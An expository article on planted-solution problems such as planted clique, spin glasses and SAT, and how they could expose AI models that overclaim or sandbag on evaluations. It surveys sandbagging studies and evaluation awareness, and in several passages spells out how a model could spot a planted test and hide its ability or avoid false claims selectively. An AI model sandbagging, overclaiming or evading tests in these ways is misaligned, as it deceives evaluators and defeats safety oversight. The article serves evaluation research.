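# Using planted-solution problems to detect AI models that overclaim or hide their abilities

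## What a planted-solution test is

A planted-solution problem is one whose maker has hidden a solution in it. The maker therefore knows an answer from the start, even when finding one without that knowledge would take an enormous amount of computing. Computer scientists and physicists have used such problems for more than two decades to test search programs, and they might also help test AI models. Unlike a search program, a model writes its own account of how well it did, and it can overstate its results. It can also do worse work than it is capable of. A solution known only to the evaluator might expose either behaviour.

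### A graph on twelve vertices

Suppose someone numbers twelve points from 1 to 12 and tosses a fair coin for each of the 66 pairs, drawing a line between the two points if it lands heads. The result is a random graph, in which the points are called vertices and the lines, about 33 on average, are called edges. The person then secretly picks five vertices, say 2, 5, 6, 9 and 11, and draws whichever of the ten edges among them are missing (usually about five). These vertices now form a clique, a set in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Finally, the person gives the graph to someone who did not watch and asks for a five-clique.

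This graph is an *instance*, one concrete problem. The list 2, 5, 6, 9, 11 is a *witness*, a solution that anyone can check quickly, here by looking up ten pairs. Finding it takes longer, because the obvious method is to go through all 792 sets of five among the twelve vertices. A computer does that instantly, so this small example is useful only for introducing the terms. Large versions of the puzzle are called the planted clique problem. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, describes a wide range of clique sizes for which exhaustive search would find the planted clique but no known fast algorithm does.

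The coin tosses alone define the *null distribution*, whose instances have nothing planted in them. Adding the secret step after the tosses gives the *planted distribution*.

*Detection* means telling which of these two sources an instance came from. On twelve vertices, a crude rule does fairly well. Planting adds about five edges, so the rule is to guess "planted" whenever the graph has 36 edges or more. By a normal approximation, it labels about 75% of planted graphs and 27% of null ones as planted. The difference, 0.48, is the rule's distinguishing advantage, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The rule errs about a quarter of the time on each kind of graph, far from what Wein calls "strong detection", which requires error rates that vanish as the instances grow.

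*Recovery* means finding the planted witness or another valid one. Detection can succeed where recovery fails, because the edge count doesn't show which vertices to pick. A null graph on twelve vertices contains, on average, 792/1024 ≈ 0.77 five-cliques by chance, so an evaluator may well get back a clique that nobody planted, which is still a correct answer.

*Refutation* means certifying that an instance has no solution. In Wein's definition, a refuter is an algorithm that outputs either NO or MAYBE. It must never output NO on a graph that contains the clique, and it must output NO on nearly every null graph. This is possible only when accidental cliques are rare. Five-cliques on twelve vertices are too common, but seven-cliques are rare enough, since at most about one null graph in 2,600 contains one. A refutation is also harder to check than a solution. Listing five vertices is enough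 to prove that a five-clique exists, but in general no comparably short proof is available that a large graph lacks a clique of a given size.

These distinctions also apply to what a model writes. "There is no clique" is a refutation, a much stronger statement than "I found no clique," which describes a failed attempt at recovery.

### Overclaiming and sandbagging

*Overclaiming* means reporting a result, a certainty or an ability that the model does not have. A model that checks 300 of the 792 sets and then announces that the graph has no five-clique has overclaimed, even if it is right. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, applies a similar standard to written solutions. Its reviewers record an overclaim when a submission "asserts more completion, generality, or verification than its argument supports".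 Typical cases are presenting a check of finitely many examples as covering an infinite family, and presenting a conditional derivation as unconditional. Models can also overclaim about their own abilities. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) uses synthetic dialogues to study models that claim capabilities they do not have.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. A sandbagging model has the ability but withholds it only in some contexts. Researchers sometimes train models to sandbag in order to study it, but the behaviour could also arise from a model's own learned objectives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that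 developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides such capabilities may go into use with too few.

A *honeypot* is a test item made to look ordinary, to reveal how a model behaves when it detects no sign of a test. A planted graph that nobody could tell from a coin-toss graph would be a honeypot in a fairly exact sense, where "ordinary" means looking like a draw from the null distribution.

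An ordinary benchmark, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions, is poor at catching sandbagging because the score depends on both ability and effort. Suppose a model can solve a fraction *a* of the items when it tries, and it tries on a fraction *e* of them. Its score is then roughly *a* × *e*. A score of 20% could come from a model that tries on every item and can solve a fifth of them, or from one that can solve four fifths but tries on only a quarter. *The Argument*, a web essay from a research programme on the limits of AI evaluation by Kovařík, Conitzer and colleagues, therefore treats a capability test as a lower bound on what a system can do.

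Evidence beyond a model's score may not reveal whether it is underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game in which a red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify them. The blue team had 160 person-hours, transcripts, varied prompts and access to the models' internal activations, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

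Multiple-choice tests can partly distinguish hidden ability from inability, using a method that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from forensic neuropsychology. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so someone who scores significantly below chance must know the answers well enough to avoid them. But the paper reports that small language models told to underperform favored particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method also doesn't apply to a task like finding a clique, which has no chance level to fall below, so a model that returns nothing scores zero whether or not it could have done better. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) derives a statistical test from a sequence of scores, but the test depends on a particular mathematical model of how the agent behaves.

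Overclaiming is hard to detect for a different reason. A benchmark with an answer key exposes wrong answers to its questions, but many of the claims one would most like to check concern problems that nobody has solved. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites and built automated validators to screen the models' answers. They concede that the validators are often wrong without a ground truth, and leave the final verdict to human experts. In Li and colleagues' *OpenProblemBench*, four AI judges reviewed the same 82 submissions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and counted 15, 13, 9 and 9 problems as solved. For another model, GLM-5.3, one judge counted one solved problem and two others counted six. Li and colleagues chose problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check, so this is probably a favourable case for judging without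 a key.

A model's forecasts about its own success are no substitute for a planted-solution test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of solving each of a set of open problems in geometric analysis, with estimates ranging from 0.50 to 0.99. It solved 9 of the 87 that counted. Even if every estimate had been 0.50, the expected number of successes would have been about 43. The model was clearly overconfident, but this could be measured only after the attempts had finished. Most of the problems stayed open, so nobody can say how far their answers were beyond the model's reach.

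### What planting adds

The evaluator hardly needs a secret for the clique problem. If a model returns five vertices, the evaluator can check whether they form a clique with ten look-ups, and an invented clique will fail whether or not a real one was planted. The secret adds only the knowledge that a solution exists.

Knowing that a solution exists helps the evaluator interpret a failure. Suppose the graph has thousands of vertices and the model reports that it contains no clique of the requested size. The evaluator might have no practical way to check this if they hadn't planted a clique. Because they did, they know the claim is false and can prove it by listing the clique's vertices. But if the model reports only that it searched and found nothing, the planted clique doesn't contradict the report. The model may be telling the truth, or it may have found the clique and hidden it. Planting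 a solution therefore exposes a false claim that none exists more or less directly, but catching sandbagging also requires a reason to think the model could find the solution.

Other problems have answers that are hard to check, and planting gives the tester a known correct answer to compare against. Optimisation problems are the standard example. In physics, a spin glass is a system of many small magnets ("spins") that each point up or down, with interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy. Computing the energy of a proposed arrangement is easy, but showing that no other arrangement has a lower energy can be about as hard as solving the problem from scratch.

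*Temperature scaling law for quantum annealing optimizers* (2017) gets round this by planting. Write the total energy *H* as a sum of small terms *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, each involving only a few spins. Pick a secret arrangement *s*\*, and choose every term so that *s*\* gives that term its lowest possible value. Then for any arrangement *s*,

*H*(*s*) = Σ *H*ⱼ(*s*) ≥ Σ *H*ⱼ(*s*\*) = *H*(*s*\*).

No arrangement has lower energy than *s*\*, so the evaluator knows the lowest energy before anyone runs a solver and can check a model's claim to have found the best arrangement by comparing that arrangement's energy with the known minimum. For some instances in the same study, the researchers did not know the lowest energy for certain, so they ran a strong search algorithm until they were confident they had found it. With those instances, an evaluator would be checking the model's claim against a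 value that had not been proved to be the minimum.

Building a solution into a problem can make the problem easier. *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (2019) describes planted problems as valuable benchmarks because their best solutions are known in advance, but notes that two earlier planting methods produced problems easier than other standard benchmarks for a wide range of solvers.

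### Where the idea comes from

The same trade-off shaped the early work on planting, which concerned satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT instance is a logical formula made up of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", whose variables can each be true or false. A SAT solver is a program that tries to find values that make every clause true. Many practical solvers are *incomplete*, meaning they can find a solution but can never show that there is none.

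This makes them hard to test. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2004) explains that when such a solver finds no solution, the formula may have none or the solver may have missed one. A complete solver can filter out the unsolvable formulas, but only at sizes it can handle, which rules out the most interesting tests. *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* (Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues) had already proposed generators that hide a known solution in a hard formula. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain) recounts that the obvious way of hiding one worked badly because most of the formula ends up pointing toward the hidden solution. Later work therefore aimed at *quiet planting*, which hides a solution so that the instance resembles an unplanted one to a stated class of algorithms.

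Quiet plants have since been used in practice. In 2021 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced Quantum-Inspired Classical Computing (QuICC), a programme to build energy-saving hardware for optimisation problems. *Solving Defense Optimization Problems with Increased Computational Efficiency* (DARPA, 2021) set a target of a fiftyfold cut in energy at intermediate problem sizes and asked teams to show that a 500-fold cut was feasible at full scale. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) say in a footnote to *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that the programme used their planting method to test its solvers, and that the resulting formulas are among the hardest anyone generated for the project.

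A SAT solver cannot pretend, though, so all of this work measures only ability. The research programme behind *The Argument* takes the step toward AI models that might hold back or misreport their abilities. Its companion page *Open Problems* poses the problem of defining a test that an AI system cannot distinguish from real use, and cites planted clique as evidence that one can sometimes embed a solution in a random instance without leaving a detectable trace. No such definition exists yet. Open questions include whether the test should withstand a single query or a long interaction in which the system probes for flaws, and how much computing power to grant the system. The programme conjectures that realistic test environments are much harder to fake than random graphs.

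As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses formally indistinguishable planted problems to catch an AI model either overclaiming or sandbagging. The closest published work has part of the design. In the auditing game of Taylor and colleagues, the secret was in the models. A sandbagging model performed well only when a password appeared in its instructions, and the red team held the passwords. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, put the secret in the problem, but planted an impossibility instead of a solution. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid problem and a copy made impossible by changing one value or assumption. Across three recent models, 12 of 90 replies failed to reject the impossible version. The evaluators knew for certain that those 12 replies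 were wrong, as they could with a planted solution, but the design doesn't make impossible problems provably hard to tell from valid ones.

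## When a hidden solution can test a model that might detect it

Unlike a search program, which treats every instance alike, an AI model might notice that a problem has a planted solution and answer differently because of it. A planted problem is therefore a fair test only if the planting is hard to detect. But for some kinds of problem, if the model cannot detect that a solution was planted, it cannot find the solution either.

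### Spotting the plant and spotting the test

A model could work out that a particular graph or formula has a solution built into it, or that someone is testing it. These are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

A request to find a large clique in a 2,000-vertex graph may suggest a test to the model even if nobody could distinguish the graph from a random one, because ordinary users hardly ever ask for this. By contrast, a model can often tell that a textbook exercise was built from a solution, as nearly all are, but the person asking may just be a student doing homework.

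A model that can tell it is being evaluated may change its behaviour and invalidate the measurement, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). A model may also suspect a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when testers asked it afterwards, but raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time.

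The mathematics in this section covers only whether a model can distinguish planted instances from null ones. A model that can't could still recognize that it is being tested, because either kind of instance could come in a message that is obviously a test.

### Measuring how well a plant is hidden

Write *P* for the planted distribution and *Q* for the null distribution. A detection test *T* looks at an instance *x* and answers "planted" or "null". Its distinguishing advantage is

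Adv(*T*) = | Pr[*T* answers "planted" when *x* comes from *P*] − Pr[*T* answers "planted" when *x* comes from *Q*] |.

The *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q* is the largest advantage that any test can have, with no limit on computing. For instances one can list, such as graphs, it equals

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

If a fair coin decides which source an instance comes from, the best possible chance of guessing the source correctly is (1 + TV)/2, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) recall in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*.

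In the twelve-vertex example with a planted five-clique, a graph that contains *N* five-cliques is *N* × 1024/792 ≈ 1.29*N* times as likely under *P* as under *Q*. This ratio is above 1 whenever *N* is at least 1, so the best test is to search for a five-clique and answer "planted" if there is one. The test errs only on null graphs that contain a five-clique by chance. If a fraction *q* of null graphs do, the total variation distance is exactly 1 − *q*. Counting edges gives an advantage of about 0.48, so *q* is at most about 0.52.

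*Contiguity* is a weaker kind of closeness, defined for instances that grow without limit. *P* is contiguous to *Q* if every event whose probability tends to 0 under *Q* also has probability tending to 0 under *P*. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) proves that contiguity rules out reliable detection, meaning a test whose error rates both tend to 0. If the probability that a test answers "planted" tends to 0 on null instances, then by contiguity it also tends to 0 on planted instances, so the test misses nearly all of them.

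Contiguity still allows guesses that are better than chance. *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (Kireeva and Bandeira, 2025) gives the example of a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 under the null distribution and on μ under the planted one. The two distributions are contiguous as long as μ stays bounded. If μ is 1, someone who answers "planted" whenever the number is above 0.5 is right about 69% of the time. With fifty numbers from the same source, the same rule applied to their average is right more than 99.9% of the time. Contiguity may therefore protect a single test item but give little protection to a long series.

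Both of these notions allow the detector unlimited computing, whereas *computational indistinguishability* limits it. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) defines it using circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates whose size measures how much computing they do. Two distributions are δ-indistinguishable by circuits of size *s* if no circuit of that size has an advantage above δ. The usual cryptographic standard is stricter and requires the advantage of every polynomial-size circuit to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c* as the instance size *n* grows.

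Two distributions can be far apart in total variation and still be computationally indistinguishable, because any test that separates them may take too long to run. A model does a limited amount of computation when it answers a question. A guarantee that covers every circuit up to some size therefore covers a model whose total computation, including any programs it writes and runs, fits within that size.

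### How small advantages add up

Evaluators usually give a model many items. Suppose they draw *k* items independently, either all planted or all null, and let *d* be the total variation distance for one item. Marcussen and colleagues state the standard bound on the distance for the whole set:

TV(*P*ᵏ, *Q*ᵏ) ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ ≤ *kd*.

For *d* = 0.01 and *k* = 50, the middle expression is about 0.395 and the one on the right is 0.5.

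Suppose a bug in the evaluator's software leaves an unmistakable mark on one planted instance in a hundred, independently, and never on a null instance. A single item then gives a model an advantage of 0.01, but a set of fifty gives it about 0.395, the chance that at least one of fifty planted items carries the mark (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the items aren't independent, the advantage can reach the full 0.5 (50 × 0.01). For example, the software might mark exactly one item, at a random position, in half of all planted sets. Each item would still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying the mark, but a model that read the whole set would find a mark in half of the planted sets.

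Slight biases add up much more slowly. Marcussen and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. Suppose a feature appears in 50% of null instances and 51% of planted ones. The advantage per item is again 0.01, but the total after fifty items is only about 0.06. Reaching 0.5 takes roughly 4,500 items, compared with 69 for the rare mark. Avital and colleagues derive a general formula with the same pattern, in which large differences between the two sources contribute in proportion to their size and small ones in proportion to the square of their size. An evaluator with limited time should probably look for rare but blatant giveaways, such as leftover formatting or suspicious vertex numbering, before slight statistical biases.

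The bound *kd* also holds when only efficient tests count, by the hybrid argument from cryptography. For fifty items, the argument uses a sequence of 51 sets. The first set is entirely null, and each later set replaces one more null item with a planted one, so the last is entirely planted. If a test separates the first set from the last with an advantage of 0.5, it must separate some pair of neighbouring sets with an advantage of at least 0.5/50 = 0.01. Those two sets differ in only one item, so anyone who can fill in the other 49 can turn the test into one for a single item.

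Filling them in requires a supply of both kinds of instance. *Computational Indistinguishability* (1998) proves that some pairs of sources can be told apart efficiently from *k* + 1 samples but not from *k*. This cannot happen when efficient programs can sample from both sources, or when the detectors are circuits, which can have sample instances built in. An evaluator who plants cliques in random graphs can easily sample from both sources. If the null distribution is the stream of real user requests, there may be no program that generates it, so a guarantee for one item may not extend to many.

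### From solving to detecting

Let *p* be the probability that a model, when it tries, returns a valid witness for a planted instance. Let *q* be the probability that a null instance has any solution at all. The model can then serve as a detector:

1. Give the model an instance and let it try.
2. Check the witness it returns.
3. Answer "planted" if the witness is valid and "null" otherwise.

On planted instances, this procedure outputs "planted" with probability *p*. On null instances, it can output "planted" only if a solution exists, which happens with probability at most *q*. Its advantage is therefore at least *p* − *q*.

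Now suppose the plant is hidden from the model to within ε. This means that no test the model could carry out, including the procedure above, has an advantage greater than ε. Then *p* − *q* ≤ ε, or

*p* ≤ *q* + ε.

Wein uses this argument, with *q* close to 0, to show that recovery is at least as hard as detection. Bresler and Jiang (2023) prove a more general version in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*. None of them applies the argument to evaluating AI models, but it doesn't depend on what kind of program does the solving.

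The argument depends on being able to check a witness quickly. With a spin glass, a model might find the lowest-energy arrangement without being able to confirm that it is the lowest. Bresler and Jiang's version can handle such problems by replacing the yes-or-no check with a score. Solving still implies detecting, as long as null instances almost never allow a score as good as the solver's.

The reverse doesn't hold, as the edge count on twelve vertices showed. Bresler and Jiang study the same gap in large graphs where the planted vertices are more densely connected than the rest but need not form a clique. The best known efficient methods for locating the dense group need a much stronger signal than an edge count needs to detect it. A model could therefore recognise a planted instance that it can't solve.

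### When null instances have no solution

If null instances almost never have a solution, *q* is close to 0 and the constraint becomes roughly *p* ≤ ε. The model then almost never finds a plant that is well hidden from it. The standard example is a planted clique too large to occur by chance but too small for any known fast algorithm to find.

Such instances can't catch sandbagging, because an honest model would fail on them too. Making them a little easier doesn't help much. Suppose a model could solve 5% of them. Given fifty, it would solve at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. It would then have found a clique of a size that random graphs almost never contain, and would have good reason to suspect the other 49 graphs. A model inclined to sandbag could find the clique privately, recognise the test and report that it had found nothing.

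The same instances are suitable for testing whether a model overclaims. The evaluator knows in advance that the model will probably fail, and the planted clique disproves any claim that no clique exists.

A well-hidden plant also lets an evaluator draw conclusions from a model's responses to null instances. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε, the rate of any easily recognised response can differ by at most ε between planted and null instances. Suppose a model says "no such clique exists" on 40% of null graphs. Those claims are probably true, so the evaluator can't mark any one of them wrong. But if ε is 0.01, the model must say the same on at least 39% of planted graphs, where the claim is always false.

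This also means that hardly any of the true announcements can rest on a sound method. A sound method for ruling out cliques would sometimes succeed on null graphs but never on planted ones, so it could be used to detect the plant. Wein uses this reasoning to show that refutation is at least as hard as detection, as do Bresler and Jiang. In the example, a sound method could account for at most about one of the 40 percentage points. The other announcements would be overclaims even though they happened to be true.

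### When null instances usually have solutions too

If nearly all null instances have solutions, *q* is close to 1 and the constraint rules out almost nothing. A model could solve 90% of planted instances and 90% of null ones, and it couldn't infer from a success which kind it had been given. A sandbagging test needs problems that a capable model can solve without learning that they are planted.

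*The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (2017) gives the example of planting a Hamiltonian cycle in a random 3-regular graph, where every vertex has exactly three edges. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the edges that visits every vertex once. Planting one means drawing a cycle through all the vertices in random order, pairing the vertices up at random, and adding an edge for each pair, starting again if an edge appears twice. The resulting distribution is contiguous to the uniform distribution on 3-regular graphs. Large random 3-regular graphs nearly always have a Hamiltonian cycle anyway, so finding one is no evidence of planting.

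Certain random formulas behave similarly. For a class of random constraint problems, *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proves contiguity even for the instance together with its solution. Even someone who saw both a planted instance and its planted solution could not reliably distinguish them from an unplanted instance and a solution picked at random.

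Plants of this kind can be hidden more securely than planted cliques. A detector with unlimited computing can find a planted solution by exhaustive search, so its *p* is 1 and the constraint gives ε ≥ 1 − *q*. If null instances have no solutions, the plant can stay hidden only from detectors with limited computing, and the evidence that it does rests on unproved assumptions about hardness. A plant can be hidden from every detector only when nearly every null instance has a solution.

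The evaluator still needs separate evidence of the model's ability, since many random problems have solutions that no known efficient algorithm finds. Planting helps less here than it does with cliques, but it is useful because it guarantees that a solution exists. If 90% of null instances have solutions, a model that fails on one may have been given one of the 10% that have none.

Problems between these extremes can measure ability to a limited extent. If half of the null instances have solutions and the plant is hidden to within 0.01, a model might solve up to 51% of the planted instances.

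### When the plant leaves a trace

If some feasible test has a large advantage, ε is large and the constraint permits any level of ability. The evaluator can then use problems that the model can solve, but a capable model may also recognise them as planted and respond selectively. On twelve-vertex graphs, a model that withheld its answer whenever the edge-count rule classified a graph as planted could hide its ability on three quarters of the planted graphs and still show it on nearly three quarters of the null ones. A model that overclaims could similarly avoid saying "none exists" wherever it suspected a plant.

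A large ε means only that detection is possible. The model may never look for the trace, or may behave the same way after finding it. A false claim is still false even if the model could have recognised the test, so a detectable plant can expose overclaiming. But the evaluator can no longer assume that the model overclaims as often on null instances as on planted ones.

Mixing a few planted instances into many null ones makes weak traces less useful to the model. If one twelve-vertex graph in a hundred is planted, the edge-count rule still flags 75% of the planted graphs, but only about 2.7% of the graphs it flags are planted. A model that sandbagged on every flagged graph would mostly be withholding answers on null graphs. Mixing does not help against an unmistakable mark, because every graph with the mark is planted.

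The evaluator can also change the null distribution. *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020) considers a large table of random numbers with slightly higher values planted in one block. Adding up the whole table can reveal that a block is present. Raising the average of the null tables to match defeats that test and makes detection harder, but part of the gap between detecting the block and finding it remains. In an AI evaluation, however, the model may compare an instance with the ordinary examples it saw in training, which the evaluator cannot adjust.

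### What each answer proves

The table below shows what an evaluator can conclude from one answer. A false statement counts as an overclaim whether the model lied or made a mistake, since an evaluator can't tell which from a single answer. "I cannot" covers any answer in which the model reports that it tried and failed but makes no claim about whether a solution exists.

| The model's answer | On a planted instance | On a null instance |
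|---|---|---|
| A valid witness | The model can solve this instance. If null instances almost never have solutions, it can also tell that this one is planted. | A solution exists by chance, and the model can find it. |
| An invalid witness | The claimed solution is false, and anyone can check this without knowing the secret. | The claimed solution is false, but whether a valid one exists remains open. |
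| "None exists" | The claim is false, and the planted witness proves it. | The claim may be true, but it is an overclaim unless the model has adequate grounds for it. |
| "I cannot" | A solution exists, but the answer alone cannot separate inability from sandbagging. | The answer fits inability, sandbagging or the absence of any solution. |

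## Planted cliques and the gap between existence and discovery

The inequality *p* ≤ *q* + ε helps an evaluator only if ε, the advantage of the best detector the model could run, is small. Nobody has proved that ε is small for planted cliques. The belief that it is depends on the *planted clique conjecture*, which researchers have tested since the early 1990s by looking for faster algorithms and by proving that families of algorithms fail.

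### From 2 log *n* to √*n*

Let the graph have *n* vertices and the planted clique *k*. The twelve-vertex graph had *n* = 12 and *k* = 5.

A null graph contains some cliques by chance. The average number with *k* vertices is

C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k*−1)/2),

where C(*n*, *k*) counts the sets of *k* vertices and the second factor is the chance that every pair in a set comes up heads. Since C(*n*, *k*) is at most *n*ᵏ, the average tends to 0 once *k* is slightly above 2 log₂ *n*. A larger clique is almost certainly a planted one, and a search through all sets of that size would find it.

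For *n* = 10,000, 2 log₂ *n* is about 26.6, but the exact formula gives a lower cutoff. A null graph averages about 12 cliques of 21 vertices and only 0.0025 of 22, so its largest clique usually has 21 vertices. There are about 9 × 10⁶⁶ sets of 22 vertices to check in an exhaustive search.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about *n*ᶜ steps for some fixed *c*. Exhaustive search doesn't, because the size of the sets it checks grows with *n*. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) surveys the polynomial-time methods. They all need *k* to be at least some constant times √*n*, and √*n* is 100 when *n* = 10,000.

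The range between 2 log₂ *n* and √*n* is called a statistical-computational gap because a planted clique of that size can be found in principle, but no known fast algorithm finds it. The planted clique conjecture, as Kunisky and Mao state it, is that for every fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects a planted clique of size *n*^(1/2−ε) or smaller. If so, no such algorithm could reliably find one either.

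### The spectral method

The simplest way to look for the clique is to count each vertex's neighbours. A vertex in a null graph has about *n*/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, and belonging to the clique adds about *k*/2. This increase is noticeable for a single vertex once *k* is around √*n*. But among *n* vertices, some outside the clique have unusually many neighbours by chance, so picking the *k* best-connected vertices works only when *k* is at least a constant multiple of √(*n* log *n*).

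In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm by using all the vertices together. Their method, slightly simplified, works as follows.

1. Write the graph as an *n* × *n* table *X*, with 1 for each pair that has an edge, −1 for each pair that doesn't, and 0 on the diagonal.
2. Compute the largest eigenvalue of *X* and its eigenvector. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per vertex, that multiplication by *X* only rescales. The eigenvalue is the scale factor.
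3. Compare the eigenvalue with 2√*n*, which is roughly its value in a null graph, where the 1s and −1s mostly cancel. Inside a planted clique nothing cancels. If *k* is above √*n*, the largest eigenvalue rises to about *k* + *n*/*k*. If *k* is below √*n*, it stays near 2√*n* and the clique leaves no visible mark on it.
4. If the eigenvalue is too large for a null graph, take the *k* vertices with the largest entries in the eigenvector, ignoring signs. Most of them belong to the clique.
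5. Go through all *n* vertices and keep those adjacent to at least three quarters of these candidates. A clique member is adjacent to every genuine member, an outsider to only about half of them, so the rule tolerates up to about a quarter of wrong candidates.
6. Check that the surviving vertices form a clique.

With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 200, the largest eigenvalue is about 250 with the planted clique and 200 without it. The original proof guarantees success only for *k* ≥ 10√*n*, or 1,000 vertices here, but later analysis showed that the eigenvalue alone detects cliques down to about √*n*. Deshpande and Montanari's message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates its estimate of each vertex's membership from its estimates for the others, finds cliques down to √(*n*/*e*) ≈ 0.61√*n*. It takes about *n*² log *n* steps, only about log *n* times as many as reading the graph.

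### Families of algorithms that fail

Researchers can prove that particular kinds of algorithm fail on such a problem, but as Kunisky and colleagues point out, current techniques can't prove that the problem is hard, even assuming P ≠ NP.

The oldest result of this kind is Jerrum's 1992 analysis of the Metropolis process, a random walk from clique to clique. At each step the walk adds a random vertex if that vertex is adjacent to all the current members, and occasionally it drops one. On 10,000 vertices it soon reaches cliques of about log₂ *n* ≈ 13 vertices. A null graph contains around 5 × 10¹⁸ cliques of that size, so the walk has almost no chance of reaching one that lies mostly inside the planted clique. But Kunisky and Mao note that the process also fails for cliques of order √*n*, which other algorithms find easily, so its failure is weak evidence that a clique is hard to find.

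Statistical query algorithms are a much broader family. They use averages of chosen functions over the data, each with a small error, instead of individual data points. Many standard methods in statistics and machine learning can work this way. A graph is a single sample, so there is nothing to average over. The lower bound therefore applies to a two-sided version of the problem, where each sample is the list of neighbours of one vertex on a given side. Efficient statistical query algorithms fail on this version when *k* is below *n*^(1/2−δ), for any fixed δ > 0.

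Sum-of-squares relaxations compute an upper limit on the size of the largest clique. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if vertex *i* belongs to a clique and 0 if not, and require *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ = 0 whenever *i* and *j* have no edge. Maximising the sum of the *x*ᵢ then gives the size of the largest clique. The relaxation of degree *d* instead assigns a value to each product of up to *d* of the variables, and maximises the same sum over all assignments that meet the consistency conditions any average over real cliques would meet. This takes about *n*^O(*d*) steps, but the best assignment need not correspond to any real clique, so the limit may be far too high.

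Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* that, on nearly every null graph, the value of the degree-*d* sum-of-squares relaxation is at least *n*^(1/2 − *c*√(*d*/log *n*)) for some constant *c* > 0, although the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ *n* vertices. The method therefore can't rule out a clique only slightly smaller than √*n*. Kunisky and Mao note that the bound doesn't cover a narrow range of sizes just below √*n*.

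### The low-degree calculation

A fourth family consists of low-degree polynomials, for which the argument is short enough to give in full. *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) introduces the technique using planted clique.

The *likelihood ratio* *L*(*X*) = *P*(*X*)/*Q*(*X*) is how many times more likely a graph *X* is under the planted distribution *P* than under the null distribution *Q*. Thresholding *L* is the best possible test, but nobody knows how to compute *L* quickly. The *low-degree likelihood ratio* *L*^≤*D* is the part of *L* that a polynomial of degree at most *D* in the entries of *X* can express. For example, the edge count has degree 1 and the triangle count has degree 3.

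The most that planting can shift the average of any polynomial of degree at most *D* is √(‖*L*^≤*D*‖² − 1) standard deviations. Both the standard deviation and ‖·‖², which means the average square, are calculated over null graphs.

To compute it, take any set *S* of pairs of vertices, which one can picture as a small pattern of edges, and let χ_S(*X*) be the product of the entries of *X* over those pairs. On null graphs each χ_S is a product of fair ±1 coins, so it averages 0, and different ones are uncorrelated. Every polynomial in the entries is a weighted sum of them. It follows that

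‖*L*^≤*D*‖² − 1 = Σ (E_P[χ_S])², summed over all *S* with between 1 and *D* pairs.

Suppose *S* touches *v* vertices. If all of them lie in the planted clique, every entry in the product is 1 and so is χ_S. If even one lies outside, *S* includes a pair decided by an ordinary coin toss and χ_S averages 0. E_P[χ_S] is therefore just the probability that all *v* vertices are in the clique:

E_P[χ_S] = *k*(*k*−1)…(*k*−*v*+1) / *n*(*n*−1)…(*n*−*v*+1) ≤ (*k*/*n*)ᵛ.

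There are at most *n*ᵛ/*v*! ways to choose the vertices. Write *N*ᵥ for the number of patterns with at most *D* edges that touch all *v* of them. Then

‖*L*^≤*D*‖² − 1 ≤ Σᵥ (*n*ᵛ/*v*!) *N*ᵥ (*k*/*n*)²ᵛ = Σᵥ (*N*ᵥ/*v*!) (*k*²/*n*)ᵛ, for *v* from 2 to 2*D*.

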